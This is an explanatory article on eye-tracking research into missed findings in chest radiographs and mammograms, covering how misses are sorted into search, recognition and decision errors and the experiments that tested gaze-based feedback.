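# Search, recognition and decision errors in radiology: what eye tracking shows about missed findings and about human review

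## How an eye tracker sorts missed findings into three kinds

Radiologists examine X-rays, CT scans and other medical images for signs of disease. Sometimes a radiologist does not report a tumour or fracture that is easy to see on the image once someone points it out. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded radiologists' eye movements to find out how this happens. They sort each miss, or false negative (a finding that is present but not reported), by whether the radiologist's eyes reached the finding and how long they stayed there.

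*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that screening misses 20 to 30 per cent of breast cancers. No reader could have found some of these, because the cancer was too faint or hidden in the tissue. Eye-tracking research concerns the others, which Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading*, call "retrospectively visible", meaning that a radiologist can see them on the old image after learning where the cancer is. Radiologists also miss things other than tumours. Doctors occasionally leave a guidewire, the thin wire used to thread a tube into a blood vessel, inside a patient. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists find such a wire obvious when they search for it but easily miss it when their attention is on something else.

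Finding out whether a radiologist looked at a cancer she missed takes an eye tracker, because her own account would be unreliable. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about 12 fixations, and then on some trials had to click on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where another person would have looked. In a follow-up experiment, the display highlighted the spot under the viewer's gaze during the search, but this barely improved people's memory of where they had looked.

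### What the device records

Most modern eye trackers shine invisible infrared light at the eye and film it. The light makes a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. As the eye turns, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to this reflection, and software uses the shift to compute where on the screen the viewer is looking (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The output is a series of screen positions with times attached. The tracker in the book chapter *Visual Search* records 60 positions a second, and the one Wolfe and colleagues used recorded 250. Some recordings fail, and Wolfe and colleagues had to drop seven of the 24 readers they recruited because their eye data were poor or incomplete.

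Software then divides the stream into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, typically for a few tenths of a second, and a saccade is the fast jump from one fixation to the next. People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so they have to keep pointing it at new places. Where a fixation begins and ends depends partly on the software's settings. Wolfe and colleagues accepted any pause of at least 50 milliseconds (ms), while Brunyé and colleagues give a minimum of about 100 ms as their example, so a very brief pause on a lesion could count as a fixation in one study but not in another.

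Researchers measure distances on the image in degrees of visual angle, which express how large something appears to the eye. At 57 cm from the screen, one degree is about 1 cm. To find how long a reader looked at a lesion, they draw a region around it and add up the durations of all the fixations inside. This sum, called the dwell time, includes return visits, so a reader who looks at a spot for 200 ms, looks away and comes back for another 300 ms has a dwell time of 500 ms there.

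The tracker records where the eyes point, which is usually, but not always, where the viewer is attending. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a person who stares at a line of text while wiggling a finger at arm's length to the side. The person can attend to the finger while their eyes, and any tracker aimed at them, stay on the text. The tracker also doesn't measure how large an area around the point of gaze the viewer took in. Brunyé and colleagues report that during a fixation the eyes make tiny movements of less than a degree, which tend towards the place where attention has shifted. These movements might partly show where the viewer is attending, but the standard sorting of misses doesn't use them.

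### The rule

The sorting rule goes back to a 1978 study of chest radiographs by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody. It works only on images where the researchers already know what is there, so most of this research is done in the laboratory. Wolfe points out that in a clinic, a patient with a missed cancer can leave and the experimenter may never learn of the error. The procedure starts with a known lesion that the reader did not report.

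1. Draw a region around the lesion. Wolfe and colleagues took either a box enclosing the lesion or a circle with a radius of 1.5 degrees around its centre, whichever was more generous.
2. Check whether any fixation landed in the region. If none did, label the miss a search error.
3. If at least one did, add up the dwell time.
4. Compare the dwell time with a threshold, which in their study was 480 ms. Label the miss a recognition error if the dwell time is shorter and a decision error if it is longer.

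Each label implies an explanation for the miss. In a search error, the reader's eyes never reached the lesion. In a recognition error, they reached it but moved on because it did not stand out from its surroundings. In a decision error, the reader noticed the spot, considered it and wrongly dismissed it. If these explanations are right, they suggest different remedies. Scanning more of the image might help a radiologist who makes search errors, but it would not help one who stares at tumours and rejects them. Brunyé and colleagues attribute fewer than half of interpretive errors to failed search, so for most errors the choice of remedy depends on whether the other two explanations are correct.

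### An invented example

Suppose a radiologist misses a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be cancer. In this invented example, the eye tracker records a fixation of 240 ms at 0.8 degrees from the nodule's centre, another of 180 ms at 1.3 degrees, and a third of 200 ms at 2.2 degrees. On a screen 57 cm away, these distances are about 8, 13 and 22 mm.

| Radius of the region | Fixations inside | Dwell time | Label at a 480 ms threshold | Label at a 300 ms threshold |
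|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 degrees | 240, 180 and 200 ms | 620 ms | decision error | decision error |
| 1.5 degrees | 240 and 180 ms | 420 ms | recognition error | decision error |
| 1.0 degree | 240 ms | 240 ms | recognition error | recognition error |
| 0.5 degrees | none | 0 ms | search error | search error |

With the 1.5-degree circle and the 480 ms threshold, the dwell time falls 60 ms short and the miss is a recognition error. With a 300 ms threshold, the same eye movements make it a decision error. If the circle shrinks to 1 degree, the 180 ms fixation falls outside it and the miss is a recognition error under either threshold. At half a degree, both fixations are outside, and the miss is classed as a search error, as if the radiologist had never looked at the nodule. Imprecision in the tracker can have the same effect as changing the radius, since an error of a quarter of a degree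 in the wrong direction would put the 180 ms fixation outside the 1.5-degree circle.

Researchers can also choose what to compare with the threshold. Brunyé and colleagues describe a version of the method that uses the length of individual fixations instead of their sum. In that version, the longest fixation on this nodule is 240 ms, so the miss stays a recognition error even at the 300 ms threshold.

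The distances and thresholds in published studies vary about as much as those in the table. Brunyé and colleagues cite one study that combined a distance of 2.8 degrees with a threshold of 600 ms, and another that set the threshold at 1,000 ms. *Visual Search* gives a threshold of 800 ms but calls the value "somewhat arbitrary and investigator dependent". There is also a reasonable case for a lower threshold, because Wolfe and colleagues cite a chest X-ray experiment in which 300 ms was enough for viewers to detect 85 per cent of the nodules they looked at directly. If that holds generally, a reader who looks at a nodule for 420 ms has usually had time to see it, and the 480 ms threshold puts some of these misses in the wrong group.

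How much this matters depends on how many misses fall near a cutoff, and many do not. The scoping review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* cites chest X-ray research in which readers looked at 65 per cent of the missed nodules for more than one second. The missed nodules that readers fixated had an average dwell time of 3.10 seconds. None of the thresholds above would classify a three-second look as a recognition error. The misses that could change category are those with brief looks or with fixations near the edge of the region. Exact percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but a difference between two groups of readers in one study, sorted by the same rule, is more reliable. Wu and Wolfe similarly distrust absolute estimates of how much of an image a reader has covered and put more faith in comparisons between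 conditions.

### What the labels assume

Choosing a better threshold would not settle what the labels mean, because they rest on two assumptions about the reader's mind.

The term "decision error" rests on the assumption that a long dwell means intensive processing. According to Wu and Wolfe, long or repeated fixations indicate that the reader knew, implicitly or explicitly, that the spot deserved attention, but then made the wrong call. The timing of other decisions gives this some support. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reviews research in which readers made between 50 and 80 per cent of their correct decisions to pass over a healthy area within the first second of looking at it, whereas 80 per cent of the areas they reported as abnormal had received more than three seconds. In the eye record, a missed nodule that received three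 seconds of gaze looks much more like a reported abnormality than like ordinary lung.

The reason for a long fixation is less clear. Brunyé and colleagues object that people also stare at things they cannot make out, so a long fixation may reflect uncertainty that leads to a wrong identification. A radiologist who never works out what a nodule is has made a different error from one who recognises it and then misjudges it. To tell the two apart, they recommend supplementing the gaze record by having readers say aloud what they see or annotate it on the image. Pupil size may also help, since the pupil widens within about a second when someone fixates a feature that is very hard to resolve. Lesions also differ in how much looking they need. *Visual Search* notes that a very large one can pop out from the background and take little time to see, so a single time cut-off classifies a quick glance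 at an obvious mass the same way as a quick glance at a faint smudge.

Memory and confidence complicate the label further. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) point out that a person may see something but forget it before responding, or not feel sure enough to report it. They cite a driving-simulator study in which drivers waiting to pull out at a junction sometimes looked straight at an oncoming motorcycle and then failed to report it. This happened more often when drivers made more head movements between looking and reporting, which suggests that later views displaced the earlier one from memory. A radiologist who examined a nodule and forgot it while reading the rest of the chest would leave the same dwell time as one who examined it and judged it harmless. Rehearsal or a cue might help the first radiologist, but the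 second would need a different standard for what to report.

The other assumption is that the viewer could have seen a lesion if a fixation landed inside a circle drawn around it, but not if every fixation landed outside. The useful field of view is the area around a fixation in which a viewer can be expected to notice a target. It shrinks when the target is small or faint, and nearby shapes can make an object unreadable at a distance where the viewer could easily identify it if it stood alone. A radius of 1.5 degrees is therefore a single guess applied to every lesion in the set.

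The guess can be wrong in both directions. A reader may fail to examine a lesion inside the circle because her attention is on something else nearby. She may also notice a lesion outside it. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on expert readers, cites findings that experts can rapidly detect abnormalities outside the fovea. An expert could notice a shadow in her peripheral vision, take it for a blood vessel and never look directly at it. The rule would then count an error of judgement as a search error. "Search error" is still the safest of the three labels, because the tracker did measure that no fixation came within a stated distance of the lesion. For "recognition" and "decision" errors, researchers infer mental events from how long the reader looked near the lesion.

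People draw the same inference outside radiology. Some AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, ask a person to allow or refuse certain actions before taking them. A log showing that the reviewer kept a flagged action open for four seconds and then approved it does not establish that the reviewer evaluated it, though a manager or an auditor might take it as evidence that they did. Unlike a gaze record, the log does not show where on the screen the reviewer looked. Even a gaze record would not prove that the reviewer evaluated the action, because the chest X-ray readers looked at the nodules they missed for an average of three seconds.

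## Chest radiographs: the first studies and the feedback tests that followed

In the 1978 experiment behind the sorting rule, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of four readers as they searched 60 chest films, 36 of which contained a lung nodule. They divided reading a film into four steps. In orientation, the reader glances at the whole film to get a rough sense of its layout. In scanning, the reader's eyes move from place to place. In recognition, the reader picks out something under the gaze as a possible nodule, and in decision, the reader decides whether to report it. A failure of scanning produces a search error, and failures at the two later steps produce recognition and decision errors. The team classed 30 per cent of the missed nodules as search errors, 25 per cent as recognition errors and 45 per cent as decision errors.

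These percentages probably rest on about 20 misses. If all four readers saw every film, they had 144 chances to miss a nodule. The scoping review by Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, lists the readers' sensitivity, the share of nodules they reported, as 0.85, which would leave about 22 misses. A total of 20 would fit the percentages exactly, with six search errors, five recognition errors and nine decision errors. With so few misses, reclassifying one moves a percentage by about five points. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for nine out of 20 runs from roughly 26 to 66 per cent, so the study could not establish that decision errors were the most common kind. It is somewhat better evidence that readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed (14 of 20, with an interval from 48 to 86 per cent).

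The obvious remedy for missed nodules was to make radiologists look at more of the film. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981) recount in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* that eye recordings had already shown radiologists leaving large parts of the lungs outside their central vision while believing they had scanned the film adequately. The same team had tested the remedy by dividing chest films into six sections and showing radiologists one section at a time, which made it hard to skip any part of the lungs. The radiologists found no more nodules than on whole films, and they made 37 per cent more false alarms (reports of a nodule where there was none). False alarms did not rise for one radiologist, who tended to switch back and forth between two sections before deciding about a doubtful spot. Carmody and his colleagues suspected that radiologists judge a spot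 by comparing it with normal structures elsewhere in the chest, and that viewing the film in pieces had prevented this.

### Where to draw the line between recognition and decision

Later papers variously give 480, 500 or 600 ms as the dwell-time threshold that separated recognition errors from decision errors in the 1978 study. The size of the region around each fixation that counted as looked at is also unclear. Carmody and colleagues, who include all three of the 1978 researchers, describe the search errors as nodules that never fell within a 3-degree useful field of view around a fixation. If 3 degrees is the diameter of this field, it matches the circle of 1.5 degrees radius that Wolfe and colleagues used. If it is the radius, the region has four times the area, and more of the misses would count as looked at.

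In a footnote to *Looking for cancer*, Donovan and Litchfield (2013) offer a possible reason for the confusion. They write that earlier work, including the 1978 study, separated the errors "based on individual samples", and that a later study of mammograms used a fixed threshold of 1,000 ms. If this means that Kundel's team took the threshold from its own readers' data, the figure was not a constant that other researchers could apply to different films. In any case, the threshold has since changed. Donovan and Litchfield adopted 1,000 ms for chest images, and a study of CT scans used a threshold as high as two seconds.

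The 1981 experiments give little support to any of these values. Carmody and colleagues made 24 films, each with one artificial nodule 1.3 cm across, and four radiologists sorted them by how visible the nodule was. Three other readers looked at a cross on a screen. A film replaced the cross for 60 to 480 ms, with either a nodule or a matching healthy spot where the cross had been. A patterned image then covered the film, and the readers said whether they had seen a nodule. Over 6,912 presentations, nodule detection improved with exposure time up to 180 ms, then levelled off at about 84 per cent. Accuracy on healthy spots kept improving until 360 ms, when it reached 95 per cent. If detection at the point of gaze is complete after 180 ms, neither a 480 ms threshold nor a one-second threshold marks the moment when a nodule becomes recognisable.

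Detection also varied widely around the average, depending on how visible the nodule was. At the longest exposure, readers detected all of the highly visible nodules but only 53 per cent of the faintest. A reader could therefore look straight at one of the faintest nodules for nearly half a second and still have an almost even chance of missing it. Longer exposures within the range tested did not help.

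A brief flash leaves no time to compare the nodule with the rest of the chest. To find out whether radiologists make such comparisons when they have time, Carmody and colleagues tracked the eye movements of four radiologists as they searched ten films, six of which had a nodule, for up to 10 seconds each. They counted a comparison whenever the eyes jumped at least 5 degrees away from the nodule and then returned. The radiologists made comparisons for 19 per cent of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 55 per cent of those reported with moderate confidence and 83 per cent of those reported with low confidence. They also made comparisons for 86 per cent of the nodules they fixated but did not report. Carmody and colleagues take this to suggest that the radiologists had recognised a possible abnormality in these cases and decided not to report it.

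This would support the idea of a decision error without relying on a dwell-time threshold. However, a trial ended as soon as the radiologist reported a nodule and otherwise ran for the full 10 seconds, so radiologists had much more time to look back at a missed nodule than at one they reported straight away. The control figure doesn't remove this problem. Carmody and colleagues contrast the 19 to 86 per cent for nodules with films without a nodule, where only 1.7 per cent of eye movements fitted the definition of a comparison. But the 1.7 per cent is a share of eye movements, while the other figures are shares of nodules. Counted by viewing, there were 59 comparisons in 94 viewings of normal films, or about two for every three viewings, although these were spread over the whole film.

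### How long readers look before each kind of decision

Dwell times are more informative when researchers compare all four possible outcomes: correct reports, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, in which the reader looks at a healthy place and rightly passes over it. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski made this comparison for chest images in 1989. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) gives average dwell times of 2.76 seconds on tumours that readers reported, 2.44 seconds on tumours that they missed and 0.51 seconds on healthy places that they passed over. Readers therefore looked at missed tumours for almost as long as reported ones, and for nearly five times as long as healthy places. About 65 per cent of the missed tumours had received prolonged attention.

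Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found a similar pattern with natural nodules. Seven experienced radiologists read 120 digital chest images with 81 nodules, and the team tracked the eyes of four of them on 45 images that held 33 of the nodules. Missed nodules received an average of 3.1 seconds of gaze, and 65 per cent of them received more than a second; the review takes both figures from this study. The 3.1-second average was half the average for detected nodules, but more than three times the 0.9 seconds that the team took as the minimum for detection. The radiologists made 80 per cent of their correct rejections within one second, while nearly 80 per cent of their positive decisions, whether correct reports or false alarms, took longer.

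Part of the difference in viewing time between detected and missed nodules may come from the procedure. In studies like this one, readers have to give the location of each nodule they report and rate their confidence in it. Their eyes may rest on the nodule while they do so, which would add viewing time that missed nodules don't get.

Manning and colleagues also checked whether the missed nodules were simply harder to see. They calculated a conspicuity index for each nodule from its size, edge sharpness, contrast and the unevenness of the surrounding tissue. The index was almost unrelated to whether the radiologists reported the nodule (R² = 0.005), and it did not differ significantly between missed and detected nodules. They conclude that the radiologists saw the nodules but sometimes took them for normal anatomy. They acknowledge that the index could be at fault, which is a real possibility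 because Carmody and colleagues had found a strong effect when radiologists judged visibility by eye.

Manning and colleagues reported that the radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, which would mean no search errors, against 30 per cent in 1978. The number of misses was again small. Four radiologists looking for 33 nodules had 132 chances, and if they missed these nodules at the overall rate of 27 per cent, there were about 36 misses. They also had up to 40 minutes for a batch of 40 images. A reader who spends a minute on a chest image is likely to look close to almost everything on it, so the share of search errors may depend partly on how much viewing time readers get in the experiment.

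Larger groups of readers made some search errors. *Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data* (2004) describes a test in which eight radiologists, eight radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) and eight novices searched 120 chest radiographs for nodules. The radiologists missed 41 per cent of them and the novices 45 per cent. The radiographers missed 47 per cent before a six-month course in reading chest images and 42 per cent after it. These differences are small, but miss rates alone are a poor measure of skill, because a reader can miss fewer nodules by reporting more doubtful spots. Search errors were a minority in every group, and wrong decisions were the main cause of unreported nodules.

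In the same test, whenever an observer looked at a spot for more than three seconds and then dismissed it, the decision was wrong. Manning and colleagues had already suggested warning readers that the longer they look at a spot, the less reliable a decision to dismiss it becomes. Van De Luecht and Reed caution that such a result from a single study may not hold in ordinary practice, where nodules are much rarer than in a test set. A radiologist who reads hundreds of healthy chests will sometimes look at a harmless shadow for more than three seconds and correctly dismiss it.

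Donovan and Litchfield published the fullest breakdown of errors by experience. They tested 40 people in four groups of ten on 30 images containing 28 nodules in total, so each group had 280 chances to miss a nodule. They drew a rectangle 1.5 times the nodule's diameter around each nodule and set the threshold between recognition and decision errors at 1,000 ms.

| Group | Misses | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
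|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 157 | 34 (22%) | 51 (32%) | 72 (46%) |
| First-year radiography students | 102 | 18 (18%) | 40 (39%) | 44 (43%) |
| Third-year radiography students | 78 | 13 (17%) | 23 (29%) | 42 (54%) |
| Experts | 77 | 13 (17%) | 37 (48%) | 27 (35%) |

In every group, people had looked at about four-fifths of the nodules they missed, which agrees with the earlier studies. The split between recognition and decision errors is less consistent. The experts made more recognition errors than decision errors, the reverse of the 1978 result, but the viewing-time threshold separating the two was about twice as long as the one usually attributed to that study. Experts also spent less time on nodules, averaging 3.13 seconds compared with 4.33 seconds for the third-year students. If experts decide faster, a fixed threshold will mislabel some of their decision errors as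 recognition errors, for example when an expert considers a nodule for 800 ms and wrongly dismisses it.

The search errors raise a smaller doubt. Donovan and Litchfield report that experts fixated 92 per cent of the 280 nodules, which leaves about 22 without a fixation. The experts missed only 13 of these, so they apparently reported about nine nodules that the tracker never recorded them looking at. They may have seen these in peripheral vision, or the tracker may have recorded their gaze slightly to one side.

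Not every study has found long looks at missed nodules. Van De Luecht and Reed also review experiments that vary how many abnormal images readers expect to see. When readers expected many, they looked at the nodules they reported for an average of 1.75 seconds and at the ones they missed for 0.31 seconds. Looks that short mean that few of the misses could be decision errors under any of the usual thresholds. The averages of two to three seconds therefore describe particular sets of films and readers, and Van De Luecht and Reed warn that differences in nodules, images and experience make the studies hard to compare.

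In *Searching for nodules*, Krupinski, Berger and colleagues (2003) recorded six radiologists' eye movements and compared their dwell times with the features of each nodule. According to the review, they found no relationship. But Krupinski herself, in an article with Borah on eye tracking in radiology, reports that the radiologists spent less total time on larger, more conspicuous nodules than on smaller, fainter ones. If so, a long look is partly a sign of difficulty. That fits the confidence ratings in Carmody's experiment, but Manning and colleagues found that radiologists' confidence in their positive decisions was closely linked to how long they had looked (R² = 0.69), and they suggest no reason why radiologists would be more confident about difficult nodules.

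### Circling the places where the reader had lingered

If a long dwell marks a place where the reader noticed something but could not identify it, sending the reader back there should recover some of the missed nodules. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested this prediction in 1990. Their test does not require agreement about what the three labels mean.

As Krupinski and Borah describe the procedure, six radiology residents (trainee radiologists) viewed 40 chest images, half of them with nodules, for 15 seconds each and pointed out any nodules they saw. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each part of the image. The residents then saw the image again, with a circle around every place they had looked at for more than 1,000 ms in total. In a separate control session, they looked at the image a second time without circles. The experimenters scored them with a measure that gives credit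 for confident marks on real nodules and takes account of marks in the wrong place. Performance rose by 16 per cent with the circles but did not change between the two looks in the control session.

Krupinski and colleagues found that residents shown the circles made 20 per cent more correct reports and 27 per cent fewer false alarms than on a second look without them, so the gain did not come from a greater willingness to report things. The researchers had expected the first change but not the second. Van De Luecht and Reed found that false alarms had the longest dwell times of all four outcomes, so many of the circles must have surrounded healthy spots that a resident had wrongly reported. This may explain the drop in false alarms, because the circles gave the resident a chance to withdraw those reports.

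The control session rules out the simplest explanation, that readers would do better on any second look, but it doesn't show that the eye tracker was necessary. A year later, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the experiment without using gaze data and circled places likely to contain a tumour. Performance rose by 21 per cent, slightly more than before. Evidently, a circle could help readers whether or not they had already stared at the place inside it.

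In another follow-up, the team marked the same places in different ways. Only a complete circle produced the large improvement. Less complete marks, such as a dashed circle, tended to increase correct reports but led to more false alarms than the complete circle did. The results with these marks were closer to the usual result in radiology, where telling readers what to look for, or even exactly where to look, had often failed to improve their overall performance.

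The 1993 paper contains five experiments on why the circle works. The images were 40 chest radiographs, half of them with a simulated tumour so faint that readers would normally detect it less than half the time. Before each image appeared, two short lines on a blank grey screen marked the top and bottom of a region 5 degrees across, and the resident fixated that region. The image then appeared with or without a circle around the region, so residents knew where to look in both conditions and only the circle differed.

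Krupinski and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a tumour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Five residents who searched the images freely for 15 seconds scored 0.50. When the lines had shown them where to look, they scored 0.61 after seeing the image for only 200 ms. With the circle as well, they scored 0.77. Other residents viewed the images for either 200 ms or two seconds, and the extra time made no significant difference, with or without the circle.

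These results fit poorly with the idea that a second look lets the reader finish an interrupted thought. Knowing where to look helped a little, and having ten times as long to examine the spot added almost nothing. The circle on the image had a much larger effect. In a third experiment, the team recorded residents' eye movements. With the circle, fixations were less scattered, and 15 per cent of them landed directly on the tumour, compared with 8 per cent without it. The average distance between a fixation and the centre of the tumour shrank only slightly, from 1.95 to 1.75 degrees.

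The circle also seems to have kept the surrounding anatomy from interfering. The team tested this by replacing half or three-quarters of the image outside the region with plain grey. Without a circle, false alarms fell from 43 per cent on the full image to 29 per cent when three-quarters of the surroundings were replaced. With a circle, they stayed at 30 to 33 per cent however much was replaced. Removing most of the chest therefore had about the same effect on false alarms as drawing a circle. This complicates Carmody's explanation of the six-section films, because here residents made fewer false alarms when they could see less of the chest. However, Carmody's radiologists had to find the suspicious spots themselves, whereas these residents only had to judge one place that the experimenters had chosen.

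A circle can also make tumours outside it harder to detect. In the last experiment, some images had a second tumour just outside the marked region, and the experimenters told four residents to report on both areas. The circle raised the residents' detection of tumours inside it from 59 to 81 per cent, but lowered their detection of those outside from 35 to 18 per cent. They saw each image for just 200 ms, so the drop might be smaller for a radiologist with time to look around. The risk still matters for feedback based on gaze, because a device that circles long dwells never circles a nodule that the reader has not looked at, and a circle nearby might make that nodule harder to notice.

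The experiments show that inexperienced readers can often recognise a faint tumour they would otherwise miss if something separates it from its surroundings. They also support the modest claim that a long dwell is a useful guide to where to put the circle. In the 1991 replication, the experimenters could choose likely places because they had prepared the images. In a clinic nobody knows where the tumours are, but an eye tracker could identify places to circle based on where the radiologist looked longest. The experiments don't show that the reader had already half-recognised the tumour, since the circles worked just as well when the experimenters ignored where the reader had looked.

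Donovan and Litchfield mention a similar result from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which watching another person's eye movements helped people identify nodules on chest X-rays. They call this method effective but think it is unlikely to be sustainable.

### Showing people where they have not looked

Search errors call for the opposite kind of feedback, which draws attention to the parts of an image the viewer has neglected. Two groups of psychologists tested this in 2017 with tasks that required no medical training.

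Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which a total of 109 people searched for a small, faint oval or rectangle hidden in an outdoor photograph or, in one experiment, in an artificial texture designed to resemble a mammogram. In the first three experiments, participants could hold down a key to see a coloured grid marking either the areas they had looked at or the areas they had not. Neither version improved their accuracy or speed. Some participants rarely pressed the key, but frequent users did no better. In the fourth experiment, the feedback was compulsory. Grey rectangles covered the whole picture and cleared only as the participant looked at them. Participants took much longer and were no more accurate.

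The fifth experiment came closest to a second reading. After each answer, participants saw only the ten areas they had looked at the least, and could then change their answer. Hits rose from 71 to 80 per cent and false alarms fell from 5 to 2 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Drew and Williams think, with good reason, that this gain was a statistical false positive. The ten areas included the target on only about 8 per cent of the trials that had one, and on those trials participants found it 46 per cent of the time, no better than without feedback. The improvement therefore didn't come from people finding targets they had failed to look at. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with targets on half the trials instead of a quarter, the gain disappeared.

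Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, found that feedback raised accuracy in one experiment, lowered it in two and made no difference in a fourth. The 369 students searched for a target that appeared in only one picture in ten. The first three experiments used crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, and the fourth used a letter T among Ls. Accuracy was scored as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. In the first experiment, a grey layer covered the picture and each segment cleared when the student looked at it. Accuracy was 64 per cent with this feedback and 50 per cent without it, and students searched for longer before giving up. In the second, the picture started clear and each segment turned grey after the student had looked at it and moved on. Accuracy was 43 per cent with feedback and 57 per cent without. In the third, the segments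 cleared automatically in reading order, without an eye tracker, and accuracy was again lower with the feedback. In the fourth, neither clearing nor covering the segments made a difference.

These failures are evidence against the idea that people miss things mainly because they don't know which areas they have skipped. They don't contradict the 1990 result, because neither group circled places where people had looked for a long time.

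The second Waldo experiment may also show how such feedback can do harm. Among students whose picture turned grey where they had already looked, 13 per cent of looks were returns to an earlier segment, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. These students also gave up on pictures without Waldo after about 19 seconds, while the control group took about 30. Peltier and Becker suggest that students who had inspected one figure in a crowded segment moved on and never came back to find Waldo beside it. Llewellyn-Thomas had proposed a very similar approach for chest films in 1969, blacking out the areas that radiologists had already viewed to make sure they covered the rest. Carmody and colleagues objected in 1981 that radiologists need to go back and compare a doubtful spot with normal parts of the chest, which they could not do if those parts had gone black.

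## Mammograms: what falls near the eyes is often not examined

Radiologists search mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for masses, which can resemble patches of normal dense tissue, and for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. In *Influence of experience on scanning strategies in mammography*, Krupinski (1996) tracked the eyes of three staff mammography specialists and three residents as they searched for both. As in the chest studies, readers looked longer at lesions they missed than at healthy places they correctly passed over. The specialists tended to find lesions earlier, while the residents searched for longer and covered more of the image.

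In a journal article published the same year, Krupinski sorted the misses into the three kinds. Wolfe and colleagues report that 25 per cent of the experts' misses were search errors, 25 per cent were recognition errors and 50 per cent were decision errors, close to the 30, 25 and 45 per cent in the 1978 chest study. For novices, the shares were 29 per cent search, 42 per cent recognition and 29 per cent decision errors.

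The experts' percentages are based on only eight misses. Three experts each looked for 25 lesions, and in those 75 chances they made two search errors, two recognition errors and four decision errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their share of decision errors, four out of eight, runs from about 22 to 78 per cent. The novices must have had at least 24 misses, since no smaller number produces their percentages. Even so, the difference between experts and novices in the share of decision errors could easily be due to chance.

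Other estimates of the share of missed breast cancers that radiologists never looked at are inconclusive. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites a range of 24 to 36 per cent. Wolfe and his colleagues mention an early study that described 43 per cent of missed cancers as "overlooked", and presume these were search errors. But a radiologist can overlook a cancer while looking straight at it, so we can't tell from the word alone where the radiologists looked.

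### About 400 misses instead of eight

The 2021 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues produced many more misses to classify. They tested readers in a darkened space at a radiology conference and got usable eye-tracking data from 17. Six specialised in mammography, and seven were residents with limited experience of it. Each reader saw 80 mammograms, each showing one breast from one angle. Sixty had a single mass and 20 were normal. Readers clicked on the mass if they saw one, or on a "next" button if the breast looked normal, and either click ended the trial.

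Each of the 17 readers had 60 masses to find. Together they clicked on only about 60 per cent, missing roughly 400 of 1,020. They also clicked on something in about half of the normal images. Wolfe and his colleagues sorted the misses using the 1.5-degree circle and the 480 ms threshold, then by whether the reader had clicked on a healthy place in the same image.

| Misses | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
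|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1996 (8 misses) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Novices, 1996 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| All misses, 2021 (about 400) | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Misses without a false alarm, 2021 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Misses with a false alarm, 2021 | 40% | 29% | 31% |

The last two rows differ mainly because of how the trials ended. A reader who mistook normal tissue for a mass and clicked on it could not keep searching, so her eyes might never have reached the real mass. These trials therefore included more search errors. A reader who clicked "next" had searched until she was satisfied that the breast was normal. The figure for all misses covers both kinds of trial, and the percentages are consistent with about six in ten misses coming with a false alarm.

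Misses without a false alarm are the better guide to ordinary reading, where marking one spot does not remove the image. They split among search, recognition and decision errors in exactly the same proportions as the misses of Krupinski's experts, and Wolfe and his colleagues call this a convincing replication. The exact match is partly luck, because with eight misses each percentage can only change in steps of 12.5 points. The larger sample is more persuasive by itself. In about three-quarters of these misses, the reader's eyes had landed on or near the mass.

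Specialists and residents did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed, although the groups, of six and seven, were too small to reveal anything but a large difference. Wolfe and his colleagues suggest that even a trainee may have mastered the basic task of finding a mass, or that the unfamiliar set-up and reduced image quality held the specialists back. The image mattered much more than the reader's level of training. Response time and accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 across images, so readers were fast and accurate on some mammograms and slow and inaccurate on others. The correlation across readers was only 0.08.

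### What a viewer can see, attend to and look at next

The 1.5-degree circle is much smaller than earlier estimates of the useful field of view. Wu and Wolfe describe a 1987 study by Kundel and colleagues in which radiologists found faint lung nodules most effectively within 3.5 degrees of a fixation. In a 1980 experiment, Carmody and colleagues showed chest films for 300 ms to imitate a single fixation. Detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze.

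A circle with a radius of 3.5 degrees has more than five times the area of one with a radius of 1.5 degrees, so using the larger circle would reclassify some search errors as recognition or decision errors. Choosing the right radius is difficult partly because "useful field of view" can mean several things.

Wu and Wolfe (2022), in *The Functional Visual Field(s) in simple visual search*, distinguish three meanings, each of which answers a different question about a fixation:

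- The resolution field is the area in which the viewer could identify the target if she knew where it was and directed her attention there. Sharpness of vision and interference from neighbouring shapes limit it.
- The attentional field is the area in which she might attend to things while her eyes stay where they are.
- The exploratory field is the area in which her eyes might land next.

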